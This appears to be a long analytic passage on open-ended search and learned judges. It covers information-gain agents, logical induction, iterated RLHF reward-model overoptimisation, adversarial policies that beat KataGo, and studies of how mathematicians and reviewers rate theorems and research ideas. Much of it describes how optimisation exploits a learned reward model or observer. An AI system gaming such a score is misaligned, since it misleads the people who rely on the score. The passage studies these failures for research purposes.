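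With random environments, the agent would stay in front of the noisy television. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore replaced surprise with information gain, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

gain = Σᵢ w′ᵢ log₂(w′ᵢ / wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the probability the agent gave to environment i before the observation, and w′ᵢ is the probability afterwards.

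Surprise and information gain can differ. Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows that one is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, which it thinks equally likely. The first toss of either coin gives one bit of surprise. Tossing the fair coin doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the coin, so the information gain is zero. Tossing the trick coin takes the agent from 50% to certainty about which kind it is, a gain of one bit, and further tosses add nothing. An agent that maximises surprise would toss the fair coin forever, while one that maximises information gain would toss the trick coin once and then stop.

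Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that their agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. The proof requires the agent to have a countable list of possible environments, to give the true one a probability above zero, and to plan perfectly across the whole list. When the list contains all computable environments, the case that interested them most, no computer could do the planning.

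The agent can also run out of things to learn. On average, its total information gain can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. With 1,024 equally likely environments, the limit is 10 bits. Once the agent has gained them, it values all actions equally. Until then, it values each bit of information equally, whether the bit is about typography or physics.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

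The agents just described have unlimited time to work out what their beliefs imply. A real observer might know the rules of arithmetic but not the trillionth digit of π. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), gives a standard for reasoning under this kind of ignorance, and comes closest in this literature to defining an unexploitable learner.

In a market for mathematical statements, a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. Each day, a theorem prover settles a few more statements. A trader is any program that runs in polynomial time, reads the prices so far, and places orders that change smoothly as prices change. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where an outcome counts as possible if the prover has not yet excluded it.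 A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one, which sets prices on day n as follows:

1. It simulates the first n traders on a list of all possible traders and stops any that would exceed a fixed budget of losses.
2. It pools the orders of the rest.
3. It searches for prices at which the pooled orders can make almost no money, however the statements turn out.

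Such prices always exist because the orders change smoothly with the price. If the traders would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, they would do neither at some price in between. If they would buy at every price, the method charges a dollar, which leaves them no profit.

A logical inductor has many of the properties we want in a learner. For example, if no efficient program can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the probability it assigns to one of these digits being a 7 settles at about 1 in 10.

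The guarantee allows a trader to make a profit as long as the profit is finite, so an inductor might lose a million dollars before it learns. It also covers only traders that run in polynomial time, and the inductor avoids exploitation by simulating them, which takes far more computation than any of them uses. In an open-ended search, the observer usually uses less computation than the search does. It spends a second or two on each artifact, and the search may spend days looking for one that the observer will rate highly.

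### What corrects the observer

In each of these results, the observer corrects its predictions when the next artifact arrives, the coin lands, or the prover settles the statement. It gets no such correction when it rates how interesting a picture is. An observer that expected a fish and got a car can learn from the error, but if it then rates the car as fascinating and people would find it dull, nothing in its data reveals the mistake.

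If the missing fact is written as a statement for the market, such as "most people would find picture 400 interesting", no theorem prover will ever settle it. Unless somebody asks the people, the share never pays out, so a trader who knows that the price is wrong can't profit by correcting it. Minimizing regret runs into the same problem. An observer could choose among 16 critics with almost no regret if it learned after each picture which critics had been right, but without that information it can't calculate their losses.

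### A fixed loss or a moving one

The 2024 definition separates the two kinds of judgement. The observer's model learns, so some of these guarantees could apply to it. The loss determines what counts as interesting, and the observer must fix the loss in advance, according to a footnote.

Updating an observer's model removes individual exploits but not their cause when the cause is the observer's loss. For example, the loss might give a weight of 90% to the shapes in a picture and 10% to its brightness, when people care only about the shapes. A search for novelty and learnability can exploit this by varying the brightness in a pattern, switching to a slightly more complicated pattern once the model has learned the first, and so on. The model improves at every step, and its regret may be tiny. But the weight on brightness stays at 10%, because prediction errors contain no information about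 whether people care about brightness.

The loss could be learned too, but the simplest method, retraining the observer on its own verdicts, would not tend to improve its judgment. The artifacts it accepted would serve as good examples and those it rejected as bad ones, so every observer would already agree perfectly with its training data. An observer that accepts static would have an archive full of static, and would be just as consistent with its data as one that rejects static. Since retraining favors neither, small training errors can shift an observer's judgment in any direction.

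An observer can also drift if it judges artifacts by comparing them with recent ones. If each round's pictures contain 2 percentage points more static than the last, an observer that always takes the latest round as its standard will be accepting pure static after 50 rounds, even though it never accepted a picture much different from those it had already accepted. The footnote is meant to prevent this, because an observer that may revise the loss in light of what the system produces can come to find almost any system open-ended.

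The footnote has a drawback, because people's interests change for good reasons. Letting the loss change according to a rule would be a compromise, but somebody has to fix the rule in advance, so the rule and the initial loss together form a larger fixed standard that applies to whole histories instead of single artifacts. Compression progress is a standard of this kind. It scores a pattern differently once the observer has learned the pattern, but the machine that reveals encryption keys can still exploit it. The other possibility is to change the loss only in response to evidence from outside the search, which makes the observer as trustworthy as that evidence.

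### An observer that nothing can surprise

Another drawback of learning to predict is that a good enough learner eventually stops finding anything new. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction makes this precise. Its ideal observer considers every program that could have produced the artifacts so far, weights each program of length L bits by 2⁻ᴸ, and predicts with the weighted mixture.

Now let the artifacts come from a deterministic program K bits long. Since that program is part of the mixture, the mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, and the argument about the 16 forecasters applies again. The observer's total log loss over the entire run is at most K bits:

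Σₜ log₂(1 / M(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) ≤ K

M is the mixture's probability and xₜ is the artifact at time t. A 500-bit program can therefore surprise the ideal observer by at most 500 bits in total, even if it runs forever. Because the total is finite, the remaining surprise must shrink towards zero. This also limits how much a distant artifact can surprise a model frozen today, since the surprise from one later artifact can't exceed the total surprise from everything up to and including it.

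Such a program could technically still satisfy the novelty condition if the losses kept rising forever but never exceeded a millionth of a bit, though few people would call that novelty. If the program also uses randomness, a related theorem shows that the ideal observer's probabilities approach the true ones. The remaining uncertainty is then irreducible, as with the flickering lamp.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers might all approximate Solomonoff induction, and so agree about which systems are open-ended. Noise aside, such observers would mostly agree that no closed program is open-ended for long.

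In practice, the bound is very loose. A search program that contains a language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is at least 112 billion bits long unless the parameters can be compressed. The bound would then allow 112,000 artifacts, each with a million bits of surprise. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, and the result for deterministic programs doesn't cover a system that takes in experimental results or contributions from people. But the result does imply that a closed program can keep surprising an observer only if the observer lacks the time, the memory or the range of hypotheses to work out what the program will do.

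A search can exploit an observer's limited computing time. Short programs can generate digits that look random unless the observer has a great deal of time, so a search rewarded for surprise could settle on artifacts that are merely hard to compute.

A limited forecaster can still be a good judge. A mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found, so new proofs could surprise her all her life without any of them fooling her. If judging interestingness were like checking proofs, an observer could be limited enough at prediction for artifacts to stay novel, without having flaws in its judgment that a search could exploit. But checking a proof follows rules, and nobody has such rules for whether a picture is worth keeping. In a trained observer, the same network also often both predicts and rates, so the artifacts it finds hardest to predict are likely to be among those it is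 worst at rating, though no theorem shows that this must be so.

### Cycling and mediocre stable states

Researchers in artificial life were studying coevolution, in which populations evolve in response to each other, long before anyone used language models as judges. They hoped for an arms race in which each side's progress would force the other to improve. Ficici and Pollack tested this hope in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998) with a game that closely resembles the 2024 definition. One population generated binary strings, and two others, one "friendly" and one "hostile", tried to predict them. A generator scored well if the friendly predictors succeeded and the hostile ones failed. Subtle changes to the rules determined whether the game was open-ended and whether an arms race occurred.

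Coevolution often ends in what Ficici and Pollack call a mediocre stable state, in which both sides play poorly and neither has a reason to change. A school would reach one if it rewarded teachers when pupils passed tests the teachers had written. The tests would become easy, everyone would pass, and nobody in the school would have a reason to complain. A task generator and an agent could reach the same state if both were rewarded when the agent succeeded.

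Populations can also cycle, as players of rock, paper, scissors do when each responds only to the other's last move. An observer that has just learned to reject static may no longer reject meaningless changes in brightness, so the search returns to brightness. After the observer's next update, the search returns to static. Each side keeps beating the other's latest version, so the cycle looks like progress when each is tested only against its current opponent.

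A more recent system suggests that filters can help. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolve small language models together with the tasks that test them. The program makes new models by merging existing ones and perturbing the result, and a larger model writes the tasks. The next version of a task can be harder if most of the small models pass it, or easier if few do. Filters discard models that write gibberish and tasks that are too similar to old ones. If no model can solve a task, the program replaces it with the earlier task it was derived from.

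Dai and colleagues tested the evolved models on standard benchmarks that the search had not used. They counted a question as covered if at least one model in a group answered it correctly. Averaged over four families of models, groups of three evolved models covered 3.99% more than three hand-picked expert models. The fairest comparison is with a single ordinary model given the same number of attempts. Against that model, the average advantage was 2.45% with three attempts and 2.04% with eight, but most of it came from one family. In the other three families, the advantage averaged only about 0.1% with three attempts and 0.4% with eight.

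The process did not collapse, and it produced gains that carried over to unseen questions, although most were small. It could rely on an answer and a scoring program for every task, which a judge of interestingness lacks. The models that judged gibberish and similarity did not learn during the run, so the observer was still fixed in those respects.

### Reward models retrained in rounds

The most direct test of a co-adapting observer is to retrain a reward model on the outputs of the policy that has been exploiting it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in the work by Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

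In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, then trained the language model to score well with that proxy. Each new proxy was therefore trained on the kind of output that the previous one had overrated.

The updates reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the model more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, with the model restarted from the same point each time, the score stayed positive at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the gains came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every variant that Wolf and colleagues tried. In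 every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores still diverged as the model moved far from the outputs on which the proxy had trained.

Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best, and most of the benefit seems to have come from having more data. A training set of constant size, sampled from all the rounds, did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. This suggests that remembering old exploits, so that the search doesn't return to them, contributed little. Averaging the proxies from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, except with larger proxies of 160 million parameters.

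The starting point for each round also mattered. Discarding the trained language model after each round and restarting from the original was safest. When each round instead continued from the last model, early over-optimisation was hard to undo, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending the last model with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

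The safest method is to start again from the original pictures after every update, which keeps past exploits out of the archive. An open-ended search can't easily do this, because its archive is supposed to accumulate, and restarting would throw away everything the search had found.

These results also depend on labels from the gold model, which graded every pair correctly by definition. The experiment therefore measures how much an observer gains from new outside judgements of its weak spots. An observer that updates on its own judgements would not get this help.

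### Go programs trained against their adversaries

Go is a better test case than language or pictures because its rules decide who won. If repeated updates could make a learned system unexploitable anywhere, Go would be a likely place. In 2022, the strongest open-source program, KataGo, was far better than any human, yet an adversary trained specifically against it won 97% of their games. The same adversary lost to amateurs.

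Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several ways to fix this. KataGo's developer had already added positions like those in the lost games to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries against it. For their own repair, they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.

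The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds but still lost to new ones. In the table, search steps measure how much the defending program looks ahead before each move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defending program | New adversary | Search steps | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained from an earlier one | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
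| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained after further repairs | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | The last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same experiments, which concludes that KataGo has become harder to attack but that its defences are incomplete. The two adversaries were trained differently, so the 56% does not show that the later repairs made KataGo more vulnerable. But the repairs had included positions from the adversary that won 65% of its games, and the new adversary still succeeded with a variation on the same strategy. Human players see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to counter particular variations without learning what they have in common.

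The computation needed for an attack also matters if the question is whether a search with limited computation could find an exploit. The last adversary in the series used 26% as much computation as the program it attacked, and the one trained separately used less than 5%. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They think that a program trained against enough different attacks might become fully robust, and that quicker ways of finding attacks would help.

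In all these tests, the adversary trained against a frozen copy of the program. The tests show that a program can still be exploitable after nine rounds of repair, once the repairs stop. They don't show how it would have done if it had kept learning while the adversary trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence in which the program changes along with its attackers, but they did not test it.

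An observer of interestingness would be harder to defend against exploits than KataGo in one respect. When an exploit beat KataGo, the loss automatically labelled it as a failure, but a picture that fools the observer is added to the archive as a success.

### Exploits that last until the next update

Perhaps an observer doesn't have to be unexploitable at any given moment. If every exploit stops working at the next update, the search only wastes a little time. Go offers some support for this view, since the exploits did no lasting damage to KataGo and each one led to a defence that kept working against that adversary.

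But an archive, unlike a Go board, isn't cleared after every game. Suppose 1% of the pictures in a breeding population fool the observer, and each of them leaves twice as many descendants per round as each of the other pictures. The ratio of exploiting pictures to others then doubles every round. About 7% of the population descends from the exploiting pictures if the observer is updated after three rounds, and 56% if it is updated after seven. Correcting the observer at that point doesn't bring back the pictures that were displaced. The language models that couldn't recover from early over-optimisation were in a similar position.

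Whether a temporary exploit is harmless therefore depends on how quickly the observer updates compared with how quickly the exploit spreads. If a search takes 40 rounds to find each new exploit and the observer takes 10 to correct it, the search is misled a fifth of the time. If the search improves and finds exploits in 10 rounds, the share rises to half. Without an outside verdict, the observer may never correct the exploit.

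A bolder reply is that the exploits may be useful. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, for example, were entered in an art competition. An artifact that enters the archive by mistake might also be a stepping stone to something that the search would never have reached with a better observer.

However, the same argument could be made for any artifact that the observer rejected. To justify keeping exploits, one would have to show that they lead to good things more often than randomly chosen artifacts do, and there is some reason to expect the opposite. Exploits of the same flaw tend to resemble each other, as the images for three kinds of lizard did, so a hundred of them may offer fewer new directions than a hundred random pictures. People also had to pick out the fooling images that were worth exhibiting. An archive can keep a few mistakes if someone with better judgement will later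 sort through them, but if the only judge is the observer that accepted them, the same flaw will lead it to select them as starting points for new artifacts.

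## Tying the observer to people or to outside tests

An observer needs outside correction, which can come from people or from a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, such as a proof checker. People can say what interests them, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is interesting.

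### Which theorems mathematicians single out

OMNI used a language model to judge what is interesting, without comparing its judgments with people's choices. Such a comparison is possible in mathematics because mathematicians leave records of the theorems they value. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff uses these records to test whether a score can pick out the same theorems.

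The data come from Mathlib, a collaboratively written library of mathematics for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Gangloff takes the 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand and looks at three ways in which people single some of them out:

- Contributors list the main results of a file in its documentation (3,205 theorems).
- Curators link theorems from four lists, which include a list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
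- Contributors call a theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem, in the note that accompanies it (1,684 theorems).

These groups hardly overlap. If we pool any two of them, at most about 10% of the theorems belong to both.

For each theorem, a program computes 15 features that are available as soon as the theorem is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the mix of subfields the proof draws on. The program converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a long proof in algebra is compared only with other proofs in algebra. A regression then fits a weight for each feature using some of the files, and Gangloff tests the weighted sum on the others.

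The rival judge is a 32-billion-parameter language model that rates how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem, on a scale from 0 to 9. Gangloff hides the theorem's name because it could reveal that the theorem is famous.

The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a theorem people singled out gets a higher score than one they didn't, when both come from the same subfield. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

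| What produces the score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features have an advantage here because they use the proof, while the model sees only the statement. When Gangloff showed the model the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on the curated lists. None of the features records whether a theorem appears in textbooks, and Gangloff's explanation is that the model has learned which results people teach and survey.

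The model's success doesn't seem to come from remembering particular papers. A separate test on mathematics papers measured how well the score picked out the results that authors stated in their introductions. The model did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on papers from 2010 to 2018, although the older papers may have been harder because their files were less complete.

### How much of the standard is shared

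If each group of people wanted something different, a designer would have to choose which group the observer should represent. Gangloff therefore fits one set of weights to all three groups and measures how much worse it performs than weights adjusted to each group. For main results, the common weights reach an AUROC of 0.758 and the adjusted weights reach 0.783. Chance is 0.5, so the common weights keep 91% of the adjusted weights' advantage over chance. They keep 99% for the curated lists and 98% for the named theorems.

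Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions and usually made them slightly worse. So algebraists and probabilists seem to value much the same things in a theorem, at least among the things these features can express. Individual authors have stable tastes, but their differences are small compared with what they share.

The agreement has limits. In Metamath, another library of formal proofs, the common weights from Mathlib identify named results with an AUROC of 0.416, which is worse than chance. Many of these results are elementary laws such as the commutative law. People name the commutative law because they refer to it constantly, but a score that rewards deep theorems ranks it near the bottom. All three Mathlib groups also come from people with a similar mathematical education, so their agreement may partly reflect what they learned to value.

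### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

The main test doesn't show how well the score would hold up under selection, because nobody wrote its theorems to get a high score from the judge. As the over-optimisation curves showed, a score can track quality under light selection but stop doing so when a search optimises for it more strongly.

The common weights favour a proof that is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several subfields. A search could exploit this by proving a dull theorem through a needless detour into topology and number theory. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, and the theorem's score would probably rise. Mathlib's contributors had no reason to write such proofs, so the regression was never trained to distinguish necessary detours from pointless ones.

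The AUROC also counts all pairs equally, whereas a search keeps only the top of the ranking. Suppose that the combined scores of main results and of other theorems follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.813 then puts the two averages about 1.26 standard deviations apart. But main results make up only 1.4% of the library, so only about one in six of the 2,800 highest-scoring theorems would be a main result. (Some of the others may be just as interesting, since contributors can overlook a good theorem.)

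Gangloff comes closer to a selection test, using 1,467 of the theorems that people had singled out. A language model wrote dull variants of each theorem, such as special cases, weaker versions and unhelpful generalisations, and an automated prover checked which were true. Gangloff then tested how often the score picked out the original from among its proved variants, usually from a group of six candidates. A random choice picks the original 21% of the time. The weights learned from main results picked it 28% of the time, and the language model 34%.

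The weights did badly partly because they favoured longer statements. Across the library, main results tend to have longer statements than minor lemmas, but within a group of variants, the weaker versions and generalisations are often longer than the original. Favouring length then favours those variants over the original, which is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Gangloff then trained new weights on similar groups of originals and variants, and success rose to 55%. Most of the gain came from features that measure how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file. Whoever wrote that text was leading up to the original theorem, so it revealed which statement was the original. Without these features, success fell to 33%. When Gangloff also removed the counts of a statement's arguments and left special cases out of the training, the score ranked the special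 case above the original in 84% of comparisons. It had apparently learned to recognise how the language model builds particular kinds of variant, much as KataGo learned to counter particular attacks.

Even this was a fairly easy test of the score, because the language model generated theorems that were meant to be dull and did not search for ones the score would overrate. In a full test, researchers would generate theorems, keep the highest-scoring ones, and ask mathematicians what they thought of them.

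### People misjudge ideas too

A designer could use human judges instead, but people also make mistakes that a search could exploit, particularly when they judge unfinished work. Two linked studies of research ideas measured how large these mistakes can be.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language processing researchers to each write one idea for a project on prompting language models. A system built on a language model wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing where they came from.

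On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the system's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas, and they found the system's ideas more exciting. But the reviewers did not agree well with each other. When Si and colleagues split them into halves and checked whether both halves chose the same best and worst ideas, the agreement was 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The best language-model judge reached 53.3%.

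Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10). A search that selected for overall scores would therefore favor ideas that sound exciting, with almost no regard for whether they could be carried out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 of these ideas carried out. They assigned each idea at random to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. New reviewers rated the papers, again without knowing the source of each idea.

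| Average rating (1 to 10) | System's ideas, before | System's ideas, after | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The ratings of the system's ideas fell significantly more than those of the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The researchers' ideas ended with higher ratings, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The ratings before an experiment also barely predicted the ratings after it. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among the system's ideas and 0.16 among the researchers'. These correlations are rough because there were so few projects, but a designer still has little reason to trust the early ratings.

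The written comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned. A proposal can also get credit for plans that are later dropped. One of the system's ideas proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer objected to that. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six of the system's ideas in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those ideas out.

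The fall may be due to how the ideas were selected, since the system's ideas had ranked at the top of a large pool and each researcher had written only one. The reviewers whose ratings fell had not done the selecting, so their random errors can't be the reason, but selection could still have inflated their ratings if the ranking system favored the same superficial qualities that impressed them. Alternatively, language models may generally write ideas that read better than they work. The study can't separate the two explanations. It also covered only prompting research and used a language model from 2024. Newer models may well produce better ideas, but that would not make it easier for a reviewer to predict how an experiment will turn out.

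Replacing the reviewers with a model doesn't solve this problem either. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that paper reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

### What a better verdict costs

The later ratings are more trustworthy because reviewers could see results, but they are far more expensive. In the first study, a review of an idea cost $25. In the second, the researchers who carried out the ideas earned $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, and each paper received about four reviews at $50 each. That comes to roughly $2,900 per idea before computing costs. Carrying out the roughly 200 distinct ideas the system generated for a single topic would cost more than half a million dollars.

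At these prices, a designer can afford outside verdicts on only a small share of the artifacts a search produces. The most useful artifacts to show people are probably those the observer currently rates highest, because any exploit steering the search must be among them. Showing people a few randomly chosen rejects would also help, since otherwise nobody would discover good work that the observer underrates.

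Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past experiments to predict whether an idea will work. Using the model to filter ideas would save money. They also propose using it as a reward for idea generators, but the generators would then be trained to maximize one more learned score, which would need fresh experiments to correct it.

### Defining open-endedness by useful information

One could test whether an artifact improves performance on something measurable instead of asking people whether it is interesting. Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy take this approach in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, where only information that helps an agent earn more reward counts towards open-endedness.

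Let θ stand for the unknown facts about a bandit environment and A for the action an agent chooses. The bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is then:

B(ρ) = inf { I(θ; A) : the average reward of A is at least ρ }

I(θ; A), the mutual information between the facts and the action, measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. "Inf" means the lowest value, or the limit the values approach, across all ways of choosing A that earn enough.

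An agent faces four levers. One pays 1 point, the others pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Pulling a lever at random earns 0.25 on average and requires no information, so B(0.25) is zero. The agent can earn 1 point every time only if it knows which lever is good, which takes two bits. Earning 0.5 on average takes only about 0.21 bits, because a slight tendency towards the right lever is enough.

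The definition requires some agent's average bit-equivalent to keep growing in proportion to time. No environment with a finite number of actions can meet this requirement, even if the agent learns an unlimited amount, as in the example of the slot machine with eight levers. If a lever's payoff is a number with endless random digits, and the agent can read it exactly, a single pull supplies infinitely many bits, but almost all of them don't count because they don't help the agent decide which lever to pull. For the same reason, the lab whose fonts keep changing would get no credit for its typography unless somebody rewarded it.

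Adding infinitely many levers isn't enough either. If their payoffs are independent and come from the same distribution, an agent that has made T pulls has tried at most T levers, and naming the best of those takes at most log₂ T bits. The total keeps growing, but much too slowly, reaching at most about 20 bits after a million pulls.

### Why the endless switches pass

The endless row of switches, which the paper calls the insatiable linear bandit, is the environment that does pass. The switches' hidden values follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of them are worth turning on. An agent that knew the exact values of 100 switches and turned on only the good ones would earn about 8.3 points per round on average, or about 16.7 with 200 switches. Because the value of one switch gives no information about the next, each extra point of average reward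 requires at least 2.9 more bits.

Learning here depends on how many switches the agent considers at once. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a guess about all the hidden values from the agent's current beliefs, then acts as if the guess were true. With infinitely many untested switches, about 16% of the guessed values are positive, so the method would turn on infinitely many switches, even though each untested switch is worth −1 on average. If a designer restricts the agent to the first M switches, the method works, but the bit-equivalent can't exceed M bits.

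The paper's solution is to let M grow, so that the agent learns about a few switches, then a few more, and so on. Zhu and Van Roy prove that some schedule for raising M makes the average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time, and that no agent can make it grow faster. They acknowledge that somebody has to supply the schedule, which may make the method fragile in practice. The rewards don't have to be unlimited. A version with rewards of only 0 or 1 also passes, because getting ever closer to certain success takes ever more information.

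### The reward comes back

The definition includes a stated reward, which people who argue against written objectives hoped to avoid. If that reward is a learned observer's score, the definition measures only how much an agent must know to raise the score.

Suppose each hidden value is the amount by which some trick changes the observer's score, and the effects of tricks add up. Most tricks lower the score, a few raise it, and there is always another useful one to find. An agent that kept discovering them would be learning open-endedly by this definition, even if people thought the artifacts were getting worse. The bit-equivalent can't detect this, because it takes the reward as given.

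The definition also doesn't cover stepping stones, because every action in a bandit problem is available from the start. In Picbreeder, by contrast, nobody could breed the car until someone had kept the face. Zhu and Van Roy list extending the definition to environments with changing states as future work.

### Proof checking and experiment

Some outside tests don't need a reward meant to capture interest. A proof checker accepts an argument if every step follows the rules, and barring bugs in the checker, a search can't get it to accept a false theorem. If an observer rates theorems and a checker verifies them, any exploit that depends on a false claim stops working.

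A proof checker does not rule out exploits that consist of true statements. All 237,115 Mathlib theorems in Gangloff's study passed the checker, but contributors marked only one in 74 as a main result. The dull variants passed, and the needless detour through topology would too. A search that kept everything provable would resemble the "British Museum algorithm" of the 1950s, which lists derivations from the axioms one after another and, as Gangloff notes, produces almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

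Experiments do a similar job for research ideas. They can show that an exciting-sounding method fails, which seems to have lowered many of the ratings in the second study by Si and colleagues. But someone still has to choose what to measure and what to compare the method with. One reviewer complained that a project had compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, although established benchmarks existed. A search that selected for favourable results could learn to choose weak comparisons, so how hard an experiment is to exploit depends on its design. Even a well-designed experiment may show only that a method improves accuracy by 2% on an unimportant task.

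How much such a test helps therefore depends on whether the observer's mistakes tend to fail it. Suppose an observer's favourites include 10 good ideas and 90 that merely sound good. If all the good ones work and only one in ten of the others does, an experiment leaves 10 good ideas and 9 bad ones. If the 90 are trivial improvements that do work, the experiment doesn't remove any of them.

Later use is an outside test that comes closer to measuring interest, and it matters most for new concepts. A definition, like a stepping stone, gets much of its value from what people later build on it. Mathlib's contributors also mark some definitions as main ones, and these are much harder to predict than main results. Features available when a definition is written reach an AUROC of only 0.609, and the language model reaches 0.549. Measures of how much later work uses the definition reach 0.677, although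 such measures added nothing for theorems.

Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. This would work best if people, rather than the system, used the definitions. In a closed search, the same program creates the definitions and decides what to build next, so it could make any definition look valuable by using it everywhere.
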